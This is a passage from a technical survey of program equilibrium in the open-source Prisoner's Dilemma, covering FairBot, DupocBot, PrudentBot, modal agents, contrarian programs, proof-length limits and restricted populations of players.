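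The outcome changes if DupocBot's limit m is much higher than CupodBot's limit k, and large enough for a proof that writes out CupodBot's whole search. CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot defects. Such a proof would also show that DupocBot's search fails. If the axioms led to a contradiction in slightly fewer than m symbols, DupocBot's search would succeed, because anything follows from a contradiction. A proof that the search fails therefore yields a proof, not much longer, that there is no such contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least about mᵋ symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. Since m is exponential in k, this is far more than k symbols when k is large. CupodBot therefore finds no proof and cooperates, and DupocBot finds the written-out proof and cooperates too.

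In other cases nobody knows whether DupocBot fails to cooperate with a program that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues define CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with DupocBot, whose text is different. But DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through proofs of at most k symbols fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot succeeds for some large k, then there is also a proof from the axioms, about k symbols long, that the axioms lead to no contradiction within about k symbols. Whether such a proof exists is an open problem. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot even though CupodTrollBot cooperates with it.

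Critch and colleagues call cooperation legible if DupocBot can verify it within its limit. They see rewarding only legible cooperation as one of DupocBot's strengths. It gives programmers a reason to write clear code. This policy is sensible for a player with limited time, but it makes DupocBot defect against some programs only because their cooperation is hard to verify.

In a discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one reader suggested that a program could include a proof of its own cooperation in its source code. Checking a proof is much faster than finding one. Suppose a program V cooperates if its opponent's text contains a valid proof, of any length, that the opponent will cooperate with V. V always answers and is unexploitable, and an opponent can use as many symbols as its proof needs. But V still omits its constant contrarian, whose text cannot contain such a proof. If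 it did, V would cooperate, the contrarian would defect, and the proof would be wrong. Somebody could write a correct proof afterwards, but adding it to the contrarian's text would produce a different program.

### Agents that act on whether a proof exists

Proof lengths are awkward to work with, so Barasz and colleagues avoid them by idealising the players. Their agents are formulas of arithmetic with one blank. Filling the blank with the number that encodes the opponent gives a statement about whole numbers. The agent cooperates if the statement is true and defects if it is false. Ideal FairBot, the corresponding version of FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

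An agent of this kind always has an action, because every statement about whole numbers is either true or false, but there may be no program that can compute it. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that an agent written as a program might never stop, and that the logical presentation does not specify what happens then. Ideal FairBot defects if no proof exists, without having to search for one.

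Ideal FairBot still meets the matching condition against ordinary programs, since PA proves every halting act of cooperation, but it fails against some other idealised agents. One is ConBot, which cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent and otherwise defects. PA is consistent, so ConBot cooperates. But by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove this, so ideal FairBot defects, and ConBot is an omitted cooperator. An ordinary program written to do the same would have to search all of PA's proofs for a contradiction before cooperating. The search would never finish, so the program would count as defecting.

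The mirror image of ideal FairBot cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. It cooperates with ConBot, but InconBot, which cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, exploits it. InconBot defects, but PA cannot prove this, because the proof would again show that PA is consistent.

| Opponent | Opponent's action | Ideal FairBot | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConBot | C | D: omitted cooperator | C |
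| InconBot | D | D | C: exploiter |

ConBot is equivalent to the constant contrarian of ideal FairBot, and InconBot is equivalent to the constant contrarian of the mirror image. Ideal FairBot's constant contrarian cooperates exactly if ideal FairBot defects against it, which happens exactly if PA does not prove that the contrarian cooperates. The statement "this agent cooperates" is therefore true exactly if PA cannot prove it. This is Gödel's unprovable sentence, and PA proves that it is equivalent to the consistency of PA. A similar argument applies to InconBot. The same construction gives every idealised agent a contrarian, so none of these agents can match all the others.

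We might try to make FairBot cooperate with ConBot by adding axioms. Barasz and colleagues write PA+1 for PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 for PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An ideal FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with ConBot. But PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so this FairBot does not cooperate with the agent that cooperates if PA+1 is consistent. The same problem arises for PA+2, PA+100, and even the system that combines all of these.

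The choice of axioms also affects whether a FairBot is safe from exploitation. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms contradict each other, as when one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second system is consistent but unsound, because its added axiom is false. A FairBot that uses it can be exploited by InconBot, which cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. The FairBot finds a proof that InconBot cooperates, so it cooperates, but InconBot defects.

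#### WaitFairBot

The WaitFairBots also depend on these stronger systems. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot_K, where PA+0 is PA itself. All the systems PA+K are consistent, so WaitFairBot_K behaves like a FairBot with stronger axioms. Proving that WaitFairBot_K cooperates is difficult because the proof must include a proof that PA+K is consistent.

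Ideal FairBot cannot find such a proof in PA, so it defects against every WaitFairBot. Each WaitFairBot then defects too, because it has no proof that ideal FairBot cooperates. Both programs defect, so the matching condition holds and the WaitFairBot is not an omitted cooperator. But they still miss a chance for mutual cooperation, since the WaitFairBot would have cooperated if it could have proved that ideal FairBot would.

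An ideal FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K, by another application of Löb's theorem, but it does not cooperate with any WaitFairBot that has a higher number. WaitFairBots cannot cooperate with each other, because the one with the lower number, or either one if the numbers are equal, would have to prove the consistency of a system at least as strong as its own.

In the discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one reader proposed that a FairBot cooperate by default with very long programs when its search fails. Others replied that a defector could then make its code long and obscure on purpose. Patrick LaVictoire, a coauthor of the paper, added that length is not the only difficulty. Any agent whose actions depend only on what it can prove about its opponents' actions will be unable to tell some WaitFairBot from a similar WaitDefectBot, although it should cooperate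 with the first and defect against the second.

### PrudentBot and the case for defecting against CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, as the matching condition requires. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because the player gets 3 and could have had 4. They propose PrudentBot, an idealised agent that adds a second test:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
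            and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second makes CooperateBot an omitted cooperator, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot is designed to fail the matching condition here, even though meeting it would be easy.

The second test needs PA+1 because of opponents like ideal FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot show that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 can show it, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. Once ideal FairBot passes this test, PrudentBot cooperates with it exactly if PA proves that ideal FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. This is the same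 rule ideal FairBot uses, so the argument for two FairBots applies, and both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason.

But the extra test also prevents PrudentBot from cooperating with some programs that would otherwise cooperate with it. *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation. This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it, because to prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. The variant then defects too. Similarly, a PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. LaVictoire's remedy is to keep PA for the first test and use PA+N, with a large N, for the second.

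Failed searches are also a problem for a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs. Duclaux and colleagues define one and show that it defects against CooperateBot for large k. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or with a copy of itself, depends on whether a proof that a search fails can fit within the same limit.

One reader of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* finds the test against DefectBot arbitrary. The reader argues that what matters to a player is whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected, and that DefectBot is a different program from the player. But some test involving a third program is hard to avoid. Barasz and colleagues prove that if an agent's action depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's action towards it, the agent cannot both provably cooperate with ideal FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the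 agent cooperates with ideal FairBot, it also proves that ideal FairBot cooperates in return. PA then proves the same thing about ideal FairBot's action towards the agent as about CooperateBot's, so the agent must treat them alike.

The authors want to defect against CooperateBot because most things that behave like it are not players at all. Besides the cold virus described earlier, LaVictoire gives the example of a rock that happens not to fall on someone. The rock has "cooperated", but nobody owes it a concession. LaVictoire adds that if the person cared about the rock's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

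This is convincing for rocks, but in an open-source game somebody wrote the opponent's code, and other programs may respond to how a player treats CooperateBot. A reader of LaVictoire's post describes a series of programs like the list in Oesterheld's argument. PsTitTatBot[0] is CooperateBot. Each later PsTitTatBot[N] runs its opponent against PsTitTatBot[N−1] and copies what the opponent does there. PrudentBot defects against PsTitTatBot[0], so PsTitTatBot[1] defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against PsTitTatBot[1], so PsTitTatBot[2] defects against PrudentBot, and so on up the series. Ideal FairBot achieves mutual cooperation with every program in the series.

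With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot gets 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against every other member of the series, while ideal FairBot gets 3 each time. If a fraction p of the opponents are CooperateBots and the rest are later members of the series, PrudentBot averages 1 + 3p, so it does better than ideal FairBot only if p is more than two thirds. LaVictoire accepts the example, but expects CooperateBots to be more common because they occur in nature.

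Another reader generalises the problem with two programs, BabyBear and MamaBear. BabyBear can be any program, and MamaBear cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with BabyBear. If BabyBear always cooperates, a player who defects against it gains 1 but loses MamaBear's cooperation. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on how many MamaBears there are for each BabyBear, which, as the reader points out, is an empirical question.

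## A program that accepts several cooperation schemes

The programs described so far fail to cooperate with different cooperators. The simulator S_D defects against any program that takes more than 1,000 steps, even if a few lines of reasoning show that it will cooperate. A proof search may fail on a program that finishes in a second but has long, tangled code. It seems natural to combine the methods, so that one succeeds where another fails. In 2013 Alex Mennen held a tournament between programs that read each other's source code. One reader describes a plan for a combined program in the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The program would have compared its opponent's text with its own, run the opponent against several DefectBots and a simulator, and cut off any run that took too long.

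The program M below cooperates if its opponent passes any of three tests. (From here on, M stands for this program and not for an arbitrary computation.)

```
def M(opponent):
    if opponent is in LIST:
        return C
    for every text of at most k symbols:
        if the text is a proof that
                opponent(text of M) = C:
            return C
    run opponent on text of M for up to T steps
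    if opponent has returned C:
        return C
    return D
```

A completed run can be written out as a proof, and Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof two sides of the same coin. The run is still useful because the written-out proof may be much longer than k symbols. A computer can run a billion steps in seconds, but it could never check every text of a hundred symbols. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation also works against programs that are hard to interpret.

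The list is useful for programs whose behavior M's author can determine but M cannot. One example is SlowBot, which checks whether any text of at most 2ᵏ symbols is a proof in PA that 0 = 1, and cooperates if it finds none. PA is consistent, so SlowBot cooperates with everyone. But a proof that SlowBot cooperates would show that PA has no contradiction within 2ᵏ symbols. By the result of Friedman and Pudlák described earlier, such a proof needs far more than k symbols when k is large. SlowBot also runs for more than T steps, unless T is larger than the number of texts it checks.

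Suppose that the list contains only S_D, and that k is large. M then does as follows, with its own action listed first:

| Opponent | Actions | Reason for M's action |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | There is a short proof that it cooperates |
| DefectBot | D, D | No test succeeds |
| CliqueBot | D, D | No test succeeds, because CliqueBot defects against M's text |
| S_D | C, C | S_D is on the list |
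| DupocBot | C, C | The proof search succeeds, by Löb's theorem |
| Its own copy | C, C | The proof search succeeds, by Löb's theorem |
| SlowBot | D, C: omitted cooperator | The proof and the run are both too long |
| K_M, the constant contrarian of M | D, C: omitted cooperator | The proof and the run are both too long |

S_D cooperates only because M checks the list first. M finds S_D's text there within 1,000 steps and returns C, and S_D copies that output. Without the list, M would still be searching for proofs when S_D stopped running it, and both would defect.

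No deterministic program outside the list can exploit M, because a proof or a completed run shows what the program does. A program that tosses a coin can exploit it. M cooperates if the coin comes up C during M's run, but the program tosses again for its real action. The second toss comes up D half the time, so the program exploits M in a quarter of plays. In Mennen's tournament, the three highest scorers among the 21 entries all ignored their opponent's code and acted randomly.

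### Adding contrarians to the list

M is a single total program because it makes finitely many comparisons, checks finitely many texts and stops the run after T steps. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to it. M's contrarian, K_M, runs all of M and returns the opposite action, whichever test produced M's answer. If M had more tests, K_M would run those too. Only a test that might run forever could make a difference, because M would then no longer be total.

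M's author can add K_M to the list, but the new version, M₁, has its own constant contrarian. Adding that one gives M₂, which also has its own, and so on.

A program can make these corrections mechanically. Let M* accept every opponent that M accepts, and also the constant contrarians of M, M₁, M₂ and all later versions. Each version contains the contrarian of the version before, so the contrarians' texts keep getting longer, and M* can generate them in order and stop once they are longer than its opponent's text. It therefore accepts infinitely many contrarians and still always answers. But the constant contrarian of M* contains M*, which is not one of the numbered versions, so M* omits it. We could start a new series from M* and automate that too, but the resulting program would also omit its own constant contrarian.

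We can also make the rule refer to the finished program. By the recursion theorem, there is a version of M that constructs the text of its own constant contrarian and accepts it. When this contrarian runs the program, it gets the answer C, so it defects against a program that cooperates with it. Without the rule, the program would have rejected its contrarian, and the contrarian would have cooperated.

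Listing the general contrarian K, which runs whichever opponent it meets, has the same effect.

### Verdicts that no longer hold

K_M is safe to list because it acts the same way against everyone. Many other opponents respond to M's text, and every new entry on the list changes that text. Consider an opponent that cooperates only with the original M:

```
def FanBot(opponent):
    if opponent = text of M:
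        return C
    else:
        return D
```

M runs FanBot, gets C and cooperates. Suppose M's author then adds FanBot to M's list to save time. This changes M's text, so FanBot defects against the new version. The new version still cooperates, because it finds FanBot on its list and doesn't run it.

Barasz and colleagues mention this danger when they discuss adding a list of programs to CliqueBot. They advise including only programs that would cooperate with the version of CliqueBot that contains the list.

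The same thing can happen without an opponent that singles out M. Suppose the author adds a thousand entries that cooperate with everyone to the list, ahead of S_D. M now needs more than 1,000 steps to reach S_D's entry. S_D stops running M before then and defects, while M continues down the list, finds S_D and cooperates. S_D now exploits M, although S_D's code is unchanged and M still cooperates with it. Such time limits were common in Mennen's tournament, where several programs defected if simulating their opponent took too long.

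Changing a program's text can also make its opponent cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues define DupocTrollBot, which defects if it finds a short proof that its opponent's text is exactly that of DupocBot, and otherwise cooperates. If a line that does nothing is added to DupocBot, DupocTrollBot cooperates with the modified program.

So after any change, the author has to check every entry again against the complete new text. One way is to run each listed program on that text, with a generous time limit, and remove those that do not cooperate. Removing them changes the text again, so the author repeats the check until nothing more needs removing. The process ends because the list gets shorter each time, and every program still on the list cooperates with the final version. But the author cannot put a removed program back just because it would cooperate with the final version, as FanBot shows.

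The proof search and the run don't go out of date in this way. Both use M's own text, which M gets through the recursion theorem, so they always apply to the version of M that is playing.

### Tests that concern a different program

A programmer might try to save work by joining finished programs together:

```
def Join(opponent):
    if CliqueBot(opponent) = C
            or DupocBot(opponent) = C
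            or S_D(opponent) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

No deterministic program can exploit CliqueBot, DupocBot or S_D, but CliqueBot can exploit Join. Join cooperates with CliqueBot because CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy, but CliqueBot defects because Join's text differs from its own. This can happen because Join tests how an opponent would treat CliqueBot, DupocBot or S_D, rather than how it would treat Join.

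JustBot makes the same mistake. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, so a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit it. FairBot can safely rely on the same proof because its opponent is playing against FairBot.

An opponent can exploit such a test without comparing texts. Duclaux and colleagues study EBot, which first runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. Otherwise EBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a simulator. TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. It defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with it. But EBot defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TitForTatBot defects against EBot. EBot cooperates anyway because none of its tests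 checks what TitForTatBot does against EBot itself.

To repair Join, we have to replace every reference to one of the original programs with a reference to Join itself. The text comparison must use Join's text, the proof must show that the opponent cooperates with Join, and the run must give the opponent Join's text. This produces a program much like M. The same applies to the list in M, where an entry is safe only if the listed program cooperates with M itself.

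A program can safely test how its opponent treats other programs if the result can only lead it to defect. For example, PrudentBot's test of how its opponent treats DefectBot makes PrudentBot cooperate with fewer programs, but does not expose it to any exploiters.

### Which schemes work together

CliqueBot defects against M whatever tests M contains. Suppose two programmers write CliqueBots with different texts, A and B. Each cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so no program can get both to cooperate. M can still meet the matching condition by defecting against both, but its player gets 1 each time.

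A player who expects to meet CliqueBots has to choose which group to join. If a fraction p of the opponents have text A and the rest have text B, submitting A earns 3p + (1−p) = 1 + 2p on average, which is 2 when the groups are the same size. A commenter on the tournament's announcement, *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, noticed that anyone who knew of a large group of CliqueBots would have a strong reason to submit a copy.

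Programmers who plan ahead can make their programs accept each other by agreeing on a pattern. They can't quote each other's full code, because each program would then have to be longer than the other. Another commenter on the announcement suggests a 117-character opening that makes a program cooperate if its opponent's text has the same opening. The rest of the program deals with all other opponents, and each programmer can write it differently. This is safe if nothing later in a program can change what the opening does. Unlike Nakayama's kin, programs with the same opening need not compute the same function. But groups that choose different openings have the same problem as different CliqueBots.

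Programs that simulate or search for proofs do better, even though they use very different methods. Oesterheld compares DupocBot, PrudentBot, ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which Critch and colleagues introduced, looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Oesterheld shows that, after a small change to PrudentBot, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other. Each pair is also an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 3 against any of them.

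If its opponent is certain to cooperate, ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate too. Proving this conditional is enough for CIMCIC to cooperate. DupocBot needs to prove outright that ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, just as it does for FairBot and the plain simulator. The same argument shows that M cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot.

PrudentBot needs the change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version only requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot then cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1−ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, it cooperates if θ is 0.9 but still defects if θ is 0.95.

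Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proofs and running time, but these limits can affect whether programs cooperate. ε-grounded FairBot waits for DupocBot to finish its search, but S_D stops after 1,000 steps and defects. Whether PrudentBot with limited proofs cooperates even with a copy of itself depends on the open problem about proof lengths described earlier.

The result doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, since it concerns only four programs. It suggests that M's proof search accounts for much of its success, because the search alone is enough for M to cooperate with programs that use quite different methods. Adding CIMCIC's test to M would be safe if the proof concerned M's own cooperation, but it might add little. CIMCIC does the same as DupocBot against all eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main set, under their convention for cases that depend on an open problem.

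### Whether to accept an unrecognised program

If an opponent passes none of M's tests, M defects. Its author could replace the last line with `return C`, and M would then cooperate unless it had evidence of defection, for example a run that ends in D. Which choice earns more depends on what the unrecognised opponents are like:

| Unrecognised opponent | M's payoff if M cooperates | M's payoff if M defects |
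|---|---|---|
| Does whatever M does | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 4 |

Suppose that a fraction q of these opponents do whatever M does, and the rest always defect. M earns 3q on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if q is greater than 1/3. The threshold is below one half because defecting against a program that matches M lowers M's payoff by 2, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by only 1.

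Opponents that always cooperate don't change the threshold, because M gains 1 by defecting against them, just as it does against opponents that always defect. So q, now the share of matching programs among all unrecognised opponents, must still exceed 1/3. SlowBot and K_M therefore give a player who cares only about payoffs no reason to trust unrecognised programs. Such a player has a reason only if distrust would miss mutual cooperation, for instance with a simulator whose code is too complicated for a short proof.

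Mennen's tournament suggests that q can be low. One entry was written to copy its opponent's action, but only if the opponent passed a further check, and it ended up defecting against everyone. Its author had expected many more simulators and more mutual cooperation. When a reader ran the tournament another hundred times, this entry averaged 36.15 points, the second-highest of the 21 entries. Three entries that always cooperated averaged about 26. Many of the entries were very simple, so a tournament with more experienced programmers might have gone differently.

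The calculation also assumes that q stays the same when M's author changes the last line. But opponents' authors may know M's code. If M cooperates with every program it can't analyse, these authors can earn 4 by submitting a defector that is hard to analyse, and q will fall.

M could instead cooperate with unrecognised opponents with some probability p. An obscure defector then scores 4p + (1−p) = 1 + 3p on average, which is less than the 3 scored by a program M recognises as a cooperator if p is below 2/3. M's player still loses p on average against each unrecognised defector, and gains 2p against each program that runs M and copies the result. The average gain is therefore p(3q−1), which is again positive only if q exceeds 1/3.

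## Populations in which matching everyone is possible

The impossibility theorem concerns a program that must match every possible opponent. If the players can submit only programs from a smaller population, one of these programs may match all the others.

By the theorem, a program U that always answers and belongs to the population can match everyone in it only if the population excludes U's constant contrarian K_U, which does the opposite of what U does against it. So a restriction helps only if it excludes K_U, or excludes U itself and lets someone play U from outside. Excluding K_U is not always enough. The population consisting of CliqueBot and z, a copy of CliqueBot with an extra line, does not contain CliqueBot's contrarian, but CliqueBot still defects against z, which cooperates with it. A program that succeeds in one population may also fail in another, as Canning found for rational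 play.

### Who counts as a player

Restricting the population requires someone to keep the excluded programs out. Nakayama defines a player as a program whose outputs are C and D, and points out that by Rice's theorem no program can decide whether an opponent is a player. For example, an opponent might run a long calculation and then return the number 7. (Taken literally, the definition requires both outputs, which would exclude even CooperateBot, but the result holds either way.) As mentioned earlier, a program also cannot decide whether an opponent is a player that always answers.

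No program can list exactly the players that always answer. Suppose a program lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, all of which always answer. Another program can take any text, find its position n when all texts are ordered by length and then alphabetically, run Pₙ on the text and return the opposite action. This program always answers, but it is not on the list because it disagrees with Pₙ about the nth text. So any mechanical rule that admits only programs that always answer also excludes some that do. Matching everyone in the population becomes possible if the excluded programs include the contrarians that would otherwise prevent it.

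### A finite set in which every pairing halts

Duclaux and colleagues call a set of programs mutually halting if each program halts with C or D against every program in the set, including itself. They work with finite sets of this kind. Four of their programs produce the following outcomes, with the row program's action first and a large k for DupocBot:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DupocBot |
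|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **TitForTatBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, matches all four programs. So does DupocBot.

Now add DupocBot's constant contrarian, which cooperates with everyone. DupocBot no longer matches everyone, but TitForTatBot matches all five.

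TitForTatBot's constant contrarian cannot join the set because it would violate the halting requirement. It would run TitForTatBot, TitForTatBot would run the contrarian against CooperateBot, and the contrarian would run TitForTatBot again, without end. Exchanging C and D in TitForTatBot's code gives a program that can take the contrarian's place. This program copies what its opponent does against DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with it. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so the exchanged program defects against TitForTatBot. With both additions, none of the six programs matches all the others. More generally, a program and its exchanged version always act differently, so if a mutually halting set contains the exchanged version of each member, no member matches everyone.

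A single program can have the same effect on any set it joins. The general contrarian K never halts against itself, so it cannot belong to a mutually halting set, but a small change removes this obstacle:

```
def K1(opponent):
    if opponent = text of K1:
        return D
    if opponent(text of K1) = C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

If a mutually halting set contains K1 and at least one other program, no program in it matches everyone, because K1 does the opposite of what each other member does against it. Adding K1 to the original four programs gives such a set. K1 cooperates with TitForTatBot and DupocBot, and both defect against it.

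Whoever chooses the set therefore has to leave out K1 and make sure that every pairing halts. Checking four programs takes 16 runs, and a fifth program adds nine. If all the runs end, the set qualifies, but a run that has not ended may still end later. CooperateBot, DefectBot and a program that runs some computation before cooperating form a mutually halting set exactly when the computation ends, so no program can decide in general whether a finite set qualifies. Even runs that end can take too long, as DupocBot's search does. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs do instead of running them. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on the open problem about proof lengths.

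Competition can also remove the programs that prevent everyone from matching. None of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main set matches all the others. CupodBot comes closest, failing only against DupocBot. The researchers simulated a population in which these programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become more common. (Their payoffs are the ones used here minus 1, which doesn't affect the result.) All 1,000 runs, each from a random starting mix, ended with mutual cooperation in every pairing, so every survivor matched every other survivor. In 955 of the runs, the survivors were CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. When the researchers added two programs that each defect only against one particular opponent, the share of runs that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 percent.

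DupocBot's constant contrarian could not spread in the final populations of the 1,000 runs. DupocBot made up at least 15 percent of each population, and the contrarian gets 0 whenever it meets DupocBot. Its average payoff would therefore be at most about 2.5, while the other programs get 3 from each other. The other programs don't need to exclude the contrarian to stop it from spreading.

### Opponents with a time limit

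Suppose that every opponent in a population answers within 1,000 steps, whatever it reads. The simulator S_D, with its limit of 1,000 steps, then matches all of them. But S_D is not a member of the population, because it can take more than 1,000 steps. If simulating one step takes ten steps, and everything else S_D does takes up to 1,000, it may take 11,000 steps.

The organisers would therefore have to give one player more time than the other. If both get 11,000 steps, S_D can meet its own copy or S_C, the version that cooperates by default, and defects against both. Raising S_D's limit to 11,000 steps gives a program that matches everyone in the larger population, but this program needs up to 111,000 steps. The next version would need 1,111,000.

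A program might instead analyse its opponents within the same time limit, without running them. The constant contrarian does not rule out that such a program matches everyone, because the contrarian may exceed the limit. But if the programming language treats the names of the two actions alike, exchanging C and D in a program's code produces a second program that goes through the same steps and keeps to the same limit. The two programs act differently when they play each other. So in such a language, whatever the limit is, no program that keeps to it matches every program that keeps to it.

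Programs that search for proofs have similar trouble when they share the same limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. Another program with the same limit k can't find a proof that AntiBot defects against its copy either.

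The organisers can easily enforce a time limit by stopping each opponent after 1,000 steps and counting an unfinished program as defecting. S_D matches these opponents too, since it defects if its own run of the opponent does not finish. Checking in advance that a program always meets the deadline is possible in principle, because a program can read at most 1,000 characters in 1,000 steps, which leaves finitely many cases. But with an alphabet of a hundred symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, too many to check one by one.

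### Programs that set conditions on each other's actions

*Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) uses a language in which programs state conditions on the players' actions instead of running each other or comparing texts. A program is a decision tree with a condition on each branch. A condition may concern any player's past, present or future actions, including the program's own. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a program needs only one condition, and it cooperates if that condition is true and defects otherwise. The program "same" cooperates if its opponent cooperates, and "opposite" cooperates if its opponent defects.

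To find the result of a game, one goes through the possible outcomes and keeps those in which every action agrees with the program's conditions. Van der Hoek and colleagues call such an outcome coherent. Here are the four outcomes for two pairings:

| Outcome | "Same" against "same" | "Same" against "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | coherent | "opposite" should defect |
| C, D | both should switch | "same" should defect |
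| D, C | both should switch | "same" should cooperate |
| D, D | coherent | "opposite" should cooperate |

"Same" meets the matching condition in every coherent outcome against any opponent. Rewording the opponent's conditions makes no difference if the new wording is logically equivalent. But "same" and "opposite" have no coherent outcome together, so organisers who want every game to have a result must leave one of them out. They must also leave out the program "I cooperate if and only if I defect", which has no coherent outcome with any opponent.

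Other pairings have too many coherent outcomes. Suppose one player cooperates exactly when both players cooperate, and the other defects exactly when both defect. Then every outcome is coherent except the one in which the first player cooperates and the second defects.

Barasz and colleagues object that a method that may give several answers, or none, is not an algorithm. Van der Hoek and colleagues regard this variation in the number of answers as natural, and compare it to the fact that a game may have several Nash equilibria or none. The comparison is reasonable for describing what could happen, but to play the game, somebody still has to choose between (C, C) and (D, D) when "same" meets "same".

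They also show that exactly one outcome is coherent if no decision depends on itself through a chain of other decisions. One can then work out the decisions in order, starting with those that depend on no others. In the one-shot game, this condition holds for "same" against CooperateBot or DefectBot, but not for "same" against "same".

In a repeated game, it is enough that all conditions concern past moves. "Same" then becomes tit for tat, but a contrarian is possible again, as a program that does the opposite of its opponent's last move. If both start by cooperating, they cycle through (C, C), (C, D), (D, D) and (D, C), with tit for tat's move listed first, so they match in only half the rounds.

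The organisers can easily check whether a submission follows the rules of this language. In the two-player one-shot game, they can also check whether a pairing has a single coherent outcome by trying all four possible outcomes. With n players there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of them is coherent is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. Each variable becomes a player who may take either action, and one extra player's conditions rule out every outcome that makes the formula false. The game therefore has a coherent outcome exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

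### Modal agents

The actions of modal agents, such as ideal FairBot and PrudentBot, also depend on each other, but each agent's action depends on what PA can prove about the opponent's actions towards the agent itself or towards simpler modal agents. A match between any two modal agents has exactly one outcome, and a program can compute it even though the agents themselves need not be programs.

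The Arbital article *Modal combat* explains the method with ideal FairBot and an agent, here called NegBot, that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with NegBot, and N the statement that NegBot cooperates with FairBot. Then F is equivalent to □N, and N is equivalent to "not □F". Substituting the first into the second gives that N is equivalent to "not □□N". Barasz and colleagues solve such equations with two theorems of provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. If a letter appears only inside □, the equation has a solution that does not contain the letter, and PA proves that all solutions are equivalent.

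One way to find the answer is to compute both actions at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □A counts as true if A is true at every lower level. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable. The table shows FairBot's action first:

| Level | FairBot against NegBot | FairBot against ConBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | D, D | D, C |
| 2 and above | D, C | D, C |

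The early levels describe what would happen if PA, or one of the stronger systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on, were inconsistent. All of these systems are consistent, so the agents actually take the actions on which the calculation settles. NegBot, like ConBot, is an omitted cooperator of FairBot. Arbital gives the right formula for N, which amounts to "PA does not prove its own inconsistency", but mistakenly calls it false.

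The organisers can enforce this restriction by accepting only formulas written in the language of provability logic, which is easy to check. A referee then computes the outcome level by level. The results in the paper by Barasz and colleagues can be checked with a program that two of them wrote.

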